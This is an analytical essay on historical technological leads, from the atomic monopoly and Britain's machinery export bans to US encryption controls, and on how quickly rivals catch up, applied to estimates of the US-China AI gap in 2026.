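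Stalin was careful in how he ran the Berlin blockade. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and Soviet forces could have made the airlift much harder by jamming radar, without firing on anyone. Instead, Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed air traffic over Berlin. The Soviets also allowed food and coal to reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone, and their army made no preparations for an immediate war. A few days into the blockade, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow. In May 1949 Stalin ended the blockade without getting what he wanted.

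Avey attributes some of this caution to fear that a war would turn atomic, though he admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, since the Soviet Union was exhausted and the United States could out-produce it. In July 1948 the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain as a nuclear signal, but this probably had no effect. None of the aircraft could carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Soviet leaders worried instead about the general likelihood that the Americans would use the bomb if war broke out.

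Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway, who concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but also, for fear of looking weak, less willing to compromise. The CIA saw no change in Soviet policy in the months after the first Soviet test, which suggests the monopoly's effect was modest. But Soviet leaders may have been waiting until they had more than a handful of bombs.

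The United States did gain influence in these years. *The Foundations of a New World Order* sets out a theory of how countries will behave when they acquire nuclear weapons. It predicts that a state that is secure and growing stronger will use them to widen its influence and support its allies, and will have less need for aggression because it can wait. This fits what the United States did in Western Europe. American leaders already had most of what they wanted and thought time was mostly on their side, so the theory also gives them a reason for restraint that has little to do with conscience or the number of bombers.

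The monopoly also alarmed the Soviet Union, which built its own bomb sooner as a result. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Stalin said that if his scientists had taken another year or so, the Americans might have "tested" the bomb on his country. He was probably wrong about Truman's intentions, but his belief led him to spend enormous sums on a bomb of his own, as the argument from fear predicts.

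### How much the precedent proves

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much the atomic monopoly should change the estimate of someone with no other evidence. The probability that the next leading state will seek permanent advantage stays at 1/2 if the United States lacked the means to dominate, falls to 1/3 if it had the means and chose not to, and rises to 2/3 if the uranium purchases, the secrecy and the Baruch Plan were a failed attempt at permanent advantage.

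In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could, for example, have prevented the Soviet Union from developing its own bomb. He said his view was tentative and asked to hear from people who knew the history better. His example is easier to defend than a claim about conquest, because the United States would have needed only to make Stalin stop his programme, and Soviet leaders were more afraid of a few bombs than American generals might have guessed.

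Even this more limited aim would have been difficult. American officials did not know when the Soviet Union would have a bomb and had no agents there to tell them whether it had stopped trying. They would have needed inspectors all over a closed country, and Stalin made a point of refusing to give way to atomic threats. If he had defied this threat, the United States would have had to back down or begin a war in which it might lose Europe. Christiano's view is most plausible for 1949 and 1950, when the American stockpile was growing quickly, and hard to accept for 1946 or 1947. The United States could not have achieved complete world domination, Bostrom's stricter standard, at any time in this period.

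The monopoly is therefore a weak precedent for restraint. The United States had an enormous lead, accepted the prospect of losing it, and did not go to war in the short time when war might have preserved it. But it held back mainly because an attack might have failed and would have killed millions of people. An AI system that could reliably disable a rival's weapons with few deaths would weaken both reasons.

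## Other technological leads and what their holders did

The atomic monopoly was one lead that lasted four years, so it can't show how leading states usually behave. Britain's industrial lead, Europe's military lead over the peoples it colonised, and American military primacy after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 all lasted much longer. For each, it helps to ask how large the lead was, whether the leading state tried to entrench it, whether that state used it to dominate others, and how it ended.

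### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skills

Britain restricted the export of manufacturing machinery for almost 150 years. Parliament began in 1696 with machines for making silk stockings. By 1786, according to *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), the restrictions covered machinery for textiles and metalwork and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. From 1718 it was also illegal to lure skilled workers abroad. An official notice in The Gazette warned that the later bans on machinery also covered parts, models and plans, and offered half of any forfeited money to whoever sued the offender.

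These laws had no end date. When William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, proposed lifting the machinery ban in 1843, he recalled that Parliament had once believed Britain could keep machine-making secret if it took the right precautions. He admitted that experience had seemed to support this belief for some time.

By 1843 Britain's ban on exporting machinery gave its manufacturers little advantage, according to figures Gladstone gave in the parliamentary debate, as reported in Hansard. Foreign manufacturers had once depended on smugglers and paid 50% more for machines than British manufacturers did. Once Belgium made machines of similar quality, the difference fell to 20 to 30%. Gladstone thought lifting the ban would save foreign buyers only 5 to 10% of the price, because they would still have to pay carriage and import duties on British machines. Machinery accounted for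 at most 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so the ban raised a foreign competitor's costs by at most 0.25% (5% of 5%) to 0.5% (5% of 10%).

Gladstone wanted repeal, so he had a reason to choose low figures. The figures also cover the last years of the ban, after other countries had built their own machine industries. The ban may have mattered much more in the 1780s.

Smugglers got round the ban by taking machines apart and sending out the pieces separately, often through the coastal trade. A single piece was worthless without the rest, so if customs officers seized one, its owner could buy it back for a nominal sum and export it. The law covered old and clumsy machines but missed some valuable new ones. In the ban's later years, the Board of Trade licensed certain exports, and merchants used the licences as cover for other shipments. Joseph Brotherton, a member of Parliament, said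 that £500,000 worth of machinery had left through the custom houses in the past year, and guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much.

Skilled workers were even harder to keep in the country. According to Hansard, a parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop those who were determined to leave. Jeremy mentions Samuel Mearbeck, who lied under oath to get out of England with his cutlery tools. The committee also found that the law kept some workers abroad, because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they came home. Parliament lifted the restrictions on artisans the same year.

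Britain's ban on exporting machinery stayed in force, and it encouraged foreigners to hire British workers who could build the machines for them. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, Joseph Hume said that foreign recruiters in Manchester had promised to leave British workers alone if Britain would sell them machines. Another member, Pascoe Grenfell, recalled that after the American war the government had stopped sales of copper sheathing to France. The French set up their own factories, and the one at Rouen became a formidable competitor.

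Gladstone similarly reported that Belgium's exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although he warned that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. But when Britain relaxed the ban on cotton machinery, manufacturers in Zurich stopped making their own because they could not compete with Lancashire. All these examples come from opponents of the ban. If they are accurate, Britain held back foreign machine makers more by selling machines than by withholding them.

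Parliament could have tried harder to enforce the ban. Charles Hindley, who represented the cotton town of Ashton, suggested making manufacturers submit a list of every machine they built. He thought exclusive access to the best machinery was too great an advantage to give up before the government also lifted the taxes on imported food and cotton. Gladstone had already told the House that the cotton and woollen industries had not objected to the licences, and that searching every parcel leaving the country would cost more than the public would tolerate.

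Some members objected to the bans on principle. The 1824 committee called the restrictions on artisans "unjust and impolitic", and Henry Labouchere called the machinery ban anti-social. But few wanted Britain to give up its lead. Labouchere hoped that repeal would make Britain "the workshop of the world", with every country buying its machines. David Sacks later made a similar argument for selling American chips to China. Stuart Wortley thought a nation was entitled to keep an advantage, but he voted for repeal because he believed Britain had already lost this one.

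Britain therefore tried for generations to entrench its lead, and stopped mainly because the attempt was failing and hurting British machine makers. The bans never gave it control over a foreign government. Its industrial wealth did help it build an empire, but mostly at the expense of countries that were not its industrial rivals.

### Ding on inventing and spreading a technology

Britain's lead outlasted the bans by several decades, but by 1914 the American economy was more than twice the size of the British one, and Germany had caught up too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they eventually change most of the economy. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology through its industries fastest gains the most from it, even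 if another country invented it.

One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. The United States replaced Britain as the foremost economy, even though Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the newest and most scientific industries of the time. This suggests that leading in new industries was not what mattered most. Ding attributes the American rise largely to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American companies used them to make interchangeable parts in one industry after another, from guns to sewing machines to bicycles. The country also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the methods to work. Britain had begun buying American machines to make rifles in the 1850s, about a decade after it stopped trying to keep its own machines from leaving the country.

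If Ding is right, a state can keep an invention from its rivals for years and still fall behind a country that makes better use of what it has. This weakens the case for bans like Britain's, and it suggests that being the first to build powerful AI might matter less than getting hospitals, factories and armies to use it. But Ding's cases unfolded over several decades, so they are poor evidence about a technology that might give its owner a decisive military advantage within a year or two, before most of the economy had adopted it.

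### European conquest overseas

European expansion is the hardest case for the sceptics, because states used military superiority to rule other peoples for generations. Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, estimates that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Both figures include Europe itself, which is 8% of the world's land, and former colonies such as the United States, so European governments ruled much less than 84% in 1914. The 1800 figure is also uncertain. When Hoffman repeated the calculation, he got between 36% and 51%, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they really controlled.

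Hoffman counts training, supply and administration as part of Europe's military technology, along with its guns, ships and fortresses. In some places the combination was overwhelming. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with a force of 167, attacked and crushed the Inca emperor's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men and captured the emperor. The Portuguese took the port of Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, from defenders who outnumbered them by nearly 20 to one.

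The same methods failed elsewhere. Headrick points out in *Power over Peoples* that Portugal's sailing ships gave it a century-long advantage in the Indian Ocean but could not overcome Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The weapons and tactics Spain used to conquer Mexico and Peru were ineffective in Chile.

Pizarro's men attacked the Incas for money, not out of fear of being dominated, since the Incas were no threat to Spain. The emperor's ransom brought them 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, which Hoffman estimates was more than they would have earned in 250 years as labourers at home. Rivalry between European states played a part in later conquests, since each state worried that another would take a territory first. But the conquered peoples were usually weak, and Europeans conquered them because it was possible and looked profitable.

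No single state held this lead, and European states spent much of the period fighting each other. But they sometimes cooperated to keep modern weapons from the people they ruled or hoped to rule. In the Brussels Act of 1890, they agreed to restrict firearm sales across most of sub-Saharan Africa. The main stated purpose was to suppress the slave trade, but the agreement also made it harder for Africans to resist conquest. Japan, which remained independent, could borrow European weapons and military methods, and by 1914 it was the only non-European power apart from the United States that would stand up to European forces.

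Most colonial rule ended between 1945 and 1975, when European armies still had far better weapons than the movements that opposed them. France had jets and helicopters in Algeria and its opponents did not, but France left in 1962.

Political scientists disagree about why superior weapons stopped being enough to defeat insurgents. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) argues that as armies became more mechanised after the First World War, they got worse at collecting information from local people, which made insurgents harder to fight. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, thinks politics mattered more than the structure of armies. Nineteenth-century colonial governments had firm support at home, little interference from other great powers, plenty of local collaborators, and the freedom to choose their battles. Their successors faced apathetic voters and hostile superpowers,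 and fewer local people would work for them. MacDonald concludes that colonial rule had become less profitable and less legitimate.

The larger empires depended on local collaborators. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British officials could govern some 300 million people in India only because Indians staffed most of the army, the police and the civil service.

If colonial armies lost because they lacked information, a state with powerful AI might solve that problem with better surveillance. AI would help less if MacDonald's explanation is right, because it might replace some of the collaborators but would not make voters at home care about an empire or stop a rival from arming the rebels.

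Europe's advantage let it destroy some states permanently without having to dominate the whole world. Spain lost Mexico and Peru in the nineteenth century, mainly to the descendants of its own settlers, but the Aztec and Inca empires never came back. Disease killed a large part of their populations. Hoffman argues that the conquest itself then kept those populations from recovering, through war, forced labour and broken families.

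### The United States after 1991

In February 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon drafted a Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that set priorities for military spending. Its first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival", either in the former Soviet Union or elsewhere. MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) reprinted part of the draft, which added that no hostile power should be allowed to dominate a region with enough resources to support a global power, and listed Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia as such regions.

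The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) traces how officials planned to do this. An early draft called for staying a "generation ahead" in weapons technology. The February version also proposed an international order that served Japanese and Western European interests well enough that they would not want to challenge American leadership. This proposal resembles Ikenberry's strategic restraint, except that the officials openly hoped it would keep other countries from becoming rivals.

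After someone leaked the draft to the New York Times, officials at the White House and State Department called it "dumb", and Senator Joe Biden criticised its vision of a Pax Americana. The Pentagon removed the phrase about a new rival. The journalist James Mann thinks the revised version kept most of the original ideas but expressed them in euphemisms, such as "hostile power" for "rival". *Choosing Primacy* (2018) describes the leaked draft as a blueprint for maintaining and extending American supremacy within an open and democratic order.

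The draft is better evidence of a wish for lasting superiority than the recent White House statements about AI. But the United States pursued that superiority much less single-mindedly over the following decade. It cut military spending and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which helped its most likely future rival grow rich. Officials expected the United States to profit from the trade, and many hoped it would make China more liberal. They may also have thought China was too far behind to worry about, much as Groves had thought of the Soviet Union.

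The United States used its superiority to replace governments in Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz calls both wars abject failures, which is fair for Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in 2021, but a little harsh for Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government never returned and the country kept holding elections, but the United States could not prevent a civil war or keep Iran from gaining influence there.

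Mateusz also gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. At most a few hundred people live there, using stone-age tools, and they have responded violently to attempts at contact. He infers that even an enormous technological gap may not let a state impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm. But he acknowledges that outsiders have little to gain from the island. How much harm is acceptable also depends on who is deciding, since Pizarro would have accepted far more than any modern Indian government.

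American military primacy has faded as China has built up its forces, although no other country has taken its place.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the United States tried to control the spread of encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. Encryption was almost entirely a government matter until the 1970s. When academics and companies began developing strong encryption of their own, the National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. The government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted their export.

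Determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies appear to have lost sales to competitors in countries without such rules. The weak versions made for export also left security holes that lasted long after the policy ended. A 1996 National Academies report found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases and legislation weakened the restrictions, and within a few years the government had largely dismantled them. As with British machinery, the controls hurt domestic companies and did not reliably keep the technology from foreigners.

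The American government never made a comparable effort to keep control of the internet. It paid for the early research and networks, then deliberately let private organisations set the technical standards, and in 1995 it privatised the infrastructure of the main network. One of those organisations later refused an American request to change the internet's protocols to make messages easier for the authorities to intercept. The United States gave up control that it might have kept, but it probably lost little by doing so, since American companies went on to run many of the most popular services.

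### What such a small sample can show

All of these leads faded or are fading, except those over peoples whose states disappeared. This tells us less than it seems to about whether leads can be permanent. If one state had gained permanent advantage over the whole world in 1600, no rival would have risen afterwards, and historians would have no series of fallen leaders to compare. Lists of great powers are skewed in a similar way, because they include the countries that caught up with Spain but rarely the Aztecs and Incas, who never did.

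The record is still informative despite this selection effect. People would still exist under a world government, and they would know that they lived under one. People today do not live under one, which is some evidence that permanent advantage is hard to get. Suppose history had contained three leads that could have become permanent worldwide. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A world that is still divided would then favour the lower estimate by almost six to one.

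History probably contains fewer than three such leads. Britain could not have conquered the other industrial powers, no European empire could have subdued all the rest, and the United States after 1991 faced a Russia with thousands of nuclear weapons. If there has been only one such lead, the comparison is between 90% and 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. The record is therefore only weak evidence that the next lead on a world scale would be temporary.

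The cases are more useful for estimating how often leaders try to entrench a lead, whether or not they succeed.

| Lead | Size | Attempt to entrench it | Use to dominate others | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | Large at first, small by 1843 | Yes, for almost 150 years | Only indirectly | Rivals learned to build machines and overtook Britain |
| European weapons and organisation | Overwhelming in some places, slight in others | Yes, through limits on arms sales | Yes, for generations | Rule ended while much of the gap remained |
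| American forces after 1991 | No equal | Planned, but pursued only in part | Replaced governments without annexing territory | Fading as China arms |
| American encryption | Near-monopoly until the 1970s | Yes, through export controls | No, though it helped with spying | Companies and academics developed their own |
| The early internet | Large | No | No | The government handed control to private bodies |

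The holder tried to entrench its lead in three of the five cases, or four if the Pentagon's partly executed plans count. Adding the atomic monopoly, with its secrecy and uranium purchases, makes it four or five of six. Laplace's rule then puts the chance that the next holder will try at about 63% or 75%. These figures are rough because four of the six leads belonged to the United States, so the cases are not independent, and a different historian might have picked others.

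Most of the attempts also required little sacrifice. Governments restricted exports, kept secrets and bought up materials, but none clearly set out to permanently hold back every other state. Britain, and later the United States with encryption, gave up their restrictions when these were plainly failing and their own companies were losing business. A government that expected AI to decide its future within a few years might tolerate such losses for longer.

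## How far apart rivals acquire dangerous technologies

Export bans and secrecy have mostly delayed rivals without stopping them, so the length of the delay matters. The acquisition lag is the time from when the first state acquires a technology to when a given rival does. For poison gas it was five months, and for nuclear weapons it has ranged from four years to more than sixty. Most estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to eight months behind the best released American ones.

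### The nuclear timeline

A fission bomb, like those dropped on Japan, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, and can be hundreds of times as powerful.

| State | First fission test | Years after US | First thermonuclear test | Years after US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
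| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | Claimed May 1998, disputed | 45.5 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | None | – |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | Claimed September 2017 | 64.8 |

Two other states built nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test. Israel has never confirmed having any, but historians generally think it assembled its first crude devices just before the Six-Day War of June 1967, which would make it a nuclear power after China and before India. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that may have been an Israeli test. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them around 1990, and admitted it in 1993. It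 is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

Tests are a convenient marker because outsiders can detect them, but a state may be able to build a bomb years before it tests one. Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the late 1980s, but it first tested in 1998, in response to a new round of Indian tests about two weeks earlier. Its lag behind the United States was therefore closer to 40 years than to the 53 years between their first tests.

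The lag between the American and Soviet thermonuclear bombs depends even more on what counts. The device the United States tested in 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. If only a design that an aircraft could carry counts, the United States first tested one in March 1954 and the Soviet Union in November 1955, a lag of about 20 months. If any bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion counts, the Soviet Union had one in August 1953, nine months after the American test of 1952. Gordin noted that American forecasts of the Soviet fission bomb were also vague about what counted.

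A state that was slower to develop one weapon could still be faster to develop the next. China tested its first fission bomb more than four years after France did, but its first hydrogen bomb 14 months before France.

The shortest lag usually matters most to the leader. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 61 years after the United States, but the American monopoly had ended after four. Lags between neighbours also matter. India was much more concerned about being ten years behind China than about being 29 years behind the United States.

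### Gas, battleships and drones

Other weapons have spread much faster. Germany released chlorine gas near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915, and Britain used chlorine against German troops at Loos on 25 September. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, so once one army had shown that it worked, the others mainly had to organise supplies and train men to release it. Germany's first attack opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but Germany had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Mustard gas, which was harder to manufacture, gave Germany a longer lead. Germany first used it in July 1917, and France did so about 11 months later.

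The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns and steam turbines, in December 1906. Germany's first equivalent, *Nassau*, entered service less than three years later, in October 1909. Britain had far more older battleships than any other country, and *Dreadnought* was so much better that it made them less valuable. A breakthrough can therefore shrink a leader's total advantage, because every country, including the leader, starts with few or none of the new weapon.

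The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in 2001. Britain followed in 2008, using drones bought from the Americans. Pakistan first carried out a strike with its own armed drone in 2015. By then China was selling armed drones to countries that American exporters would not supply, and buyers such as Iraq and Nigeria were soon using them. A country that found a willing seller needed only money and some training, and could avoid the wait of more than a decade that designing its own might involve.

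The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers an explanation for these differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The money matters less if the technology also has commercial uses, because private buyers share the cost. Change is hardest when an innovation threatens the jobs and habits of people in senior posts.

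Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but air forces that already had bombers could add them without much upheaval. In Horowitz's theory, such weapons favour rich states that are already powerful. Aircraft carriers are both expensive and difficult to operate well, because pilots and ships' crews need many years to learn to work together. Britain had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet a century later few navies could operate one effectively, and no other navy could do so on the American scale. States that cannot adopt an innovation can still respond to it, for example by finding an ally that has it or a cheap way to counter it.

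In a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, which would limit the benefit of having it first. If the most useful military systems were specialised, the leader would keep its advantage longer. The financial barrier is also much higher for training a leading model than for running a copy of it, which can be fairly cheap.

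### Why rivals take so long

Once one state has shown that a technology works, its rivals can pursue it without fearing that it is impossible. Until August 1945, a government that wanted an atomic bomb had to risk a huge sum on something that might never work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it did. Within days, the United States also published the Smyth Report, an official history of its bomb project, which showed foreign scientists which ways of producing bomb material had worked.

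AI developers have learned from each other in a similar way. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good on many tests of mathematics and programming.

Knowledge alone did not make later bomb projects quick. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and according to Gordin no later country has built a bomb faster, although all of them knew from the start that one would work. The physics was easier than making enriched uranium and plutonium, and Soviet scientists had begun working it out in the middle of the war. The United States had spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money on making these materials, and other countries had to build similar plants to produce them.

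Spying can shorten the work of designing a bomb and of producing the material for it. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. By that estimate, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted five or six years instead of four. Pakistan benefited even more, because the engineer A. Q. Khan returned from the Netherlands in the 1970s with designs for centrifuges to enrich uranium and knew which companies sold the parts.

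Much of the rest of the lag comes from states choosing to start later. China's leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955, nine and a half years after the first American test, and the work took almost ten more years. Half of China's lag passed before the project began, though the country spent the first four of those years fighting a civil war or preparing for one. Britain made the same decision in January 1947 and took less than six years to build its bomb.

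Many states capable of building a nuclear bomb never tried, or stopped early. Bethe and Seitz's five-year forecast of 1946 covered the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, but only the first three ever tested a bomb. Canada took part in the Manhattan Project but did not build its own bomb. A long lag can therefore mean that a rival cannot catch up or that it has not tried, perhaps because an ally protects it or a treaty restrains its neighbours. The leader will find it hard to tell which from outside, and a rival that has not tried can still decide to.

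### The gap between American and Chinese AI

AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test to show when a country has acquired a capability. Evaluators therefore estimate the gap between American and Chinese models by giving many models the same tasks, finding which older American model a new Chinese one matches, and counting the months between their releases.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a method from exam design to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

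p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. CAISI converts the result to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If GPT-5.5 would solve a task 90% of the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 39% of the time. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind.

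Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, which it uses to compare American models with Chinese ones and open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Two studies cover only hacking skill: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI.

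| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
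| Barry | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo with closed models, December 2026 | 177 days |

In 2026, the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable substitute for the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two gaps are not quite the same, since DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot are Chinese but Amazon is American.

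Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind, though the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company's own estimate as three to six months. Across 17 benchmarks, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, sometimes by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate.

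The gap between rivals can vary by task, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, illustrates. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then beat the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none.

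Moonshot improved K3 over the next three months. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. The late-2026 figures are consistent with a lag of about three months on general tests and six or seven months in hacking. Someone worried about military power should give more weight to the hacking figure.

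### Models that laboratories hold back

All these estimates use release dates, but a laboratory can have a model for months before releasing it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in November and releases it at once. The releases are four months apart, but the American company had the capability ten months before the Chinese company did.

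This partly happened in 2026. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, and AISI found that it and one other model made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since testing began. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, pointed out that the July rankings that placed K3 close to the top left out Mythos because it was not public. A government that looked only at those rankings would have underestimated the American lead.

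Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models proprietary. If they are, comparisons based on open-weight models overstate how far China lags.

Researchers also cannot measure a lag until the follower has caught up. In 1947, people could only guess how far behind the Soviet Union was. AISI cautions that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos. If American companies have recently made a discovery that is unusually hard to copy, it is too early to tell, because the evidence would be a long delay before others match it.

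### Copying, theft and open release

A company can distill a better AI model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and training its own model to respond in the same way. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

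Distillation helps a follower more than a would-be leader, because it cannot start until someone else's model is available. It also gives a company a reason to keep its strongest model private, since this hides the company's lead and protects it by preventing outsiders from querying the model to distil it.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blames better American safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November 2026 and may not be released until 2027. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own design. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), on the Chinese site Ifeng, the commentator She Zongming argues that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved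 after the Americans had tightened their defences. That is a fair reply to the claim of total dependence, but some distillation may have got through, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. Companies on both sides also have commercial reasons for the accounts they give.

Stealing the weights themselves would be faster. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and tampering with equipment.

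Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the finished model, though not the chips to run it at scale or the knowledge to build the next one. A successful theft could still cut the lag for that model to nearly zero. The leader might not find out, and could then overestimate its lead when deciding whether to rely on it.

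When a company publishes a model's weights, every country with suitable chips can have the model. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly, because the third, fourth and fifth states each had to build their own industry, which took years. AI may reach the second country months after the first, and then reach everyone else almost at once.

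AISI points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. Published models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far.

### The window and the danger

A government should plan for the months or years when only one state has a dangerous technology, and also for rivals getting it later. Gas, dreadnoughts, atomic bombs and armed drones all reached the leader's serious rivals. AI could be an exception if the leader used its time alone to stop the others or if its lead grew faster than they could follow.

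How long the leader can exploit its position depends on more than the lag. The window opens when the leader has turned the technology into usable force, and closes when its rival can do the same or has found a defence. As a rough formula:

window = acquisition lag + rival's time to deploy − leader's time to deploy.

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead in hacking and both governments need four months to put a new model to use. The United States would then have the capability alone for six months. If China needs only one month and the United States needs six, that period shrinks to one month. A state with a slow bureaucracy can waste a technological lead, as Germany wasted the surprise of its gas attack at Ypres because it lacked reserves. Anthropic expects governments to be able to field new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs little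 new equipment, but Horowitz's work on organisations is a reason to doubt it for armies and navies.

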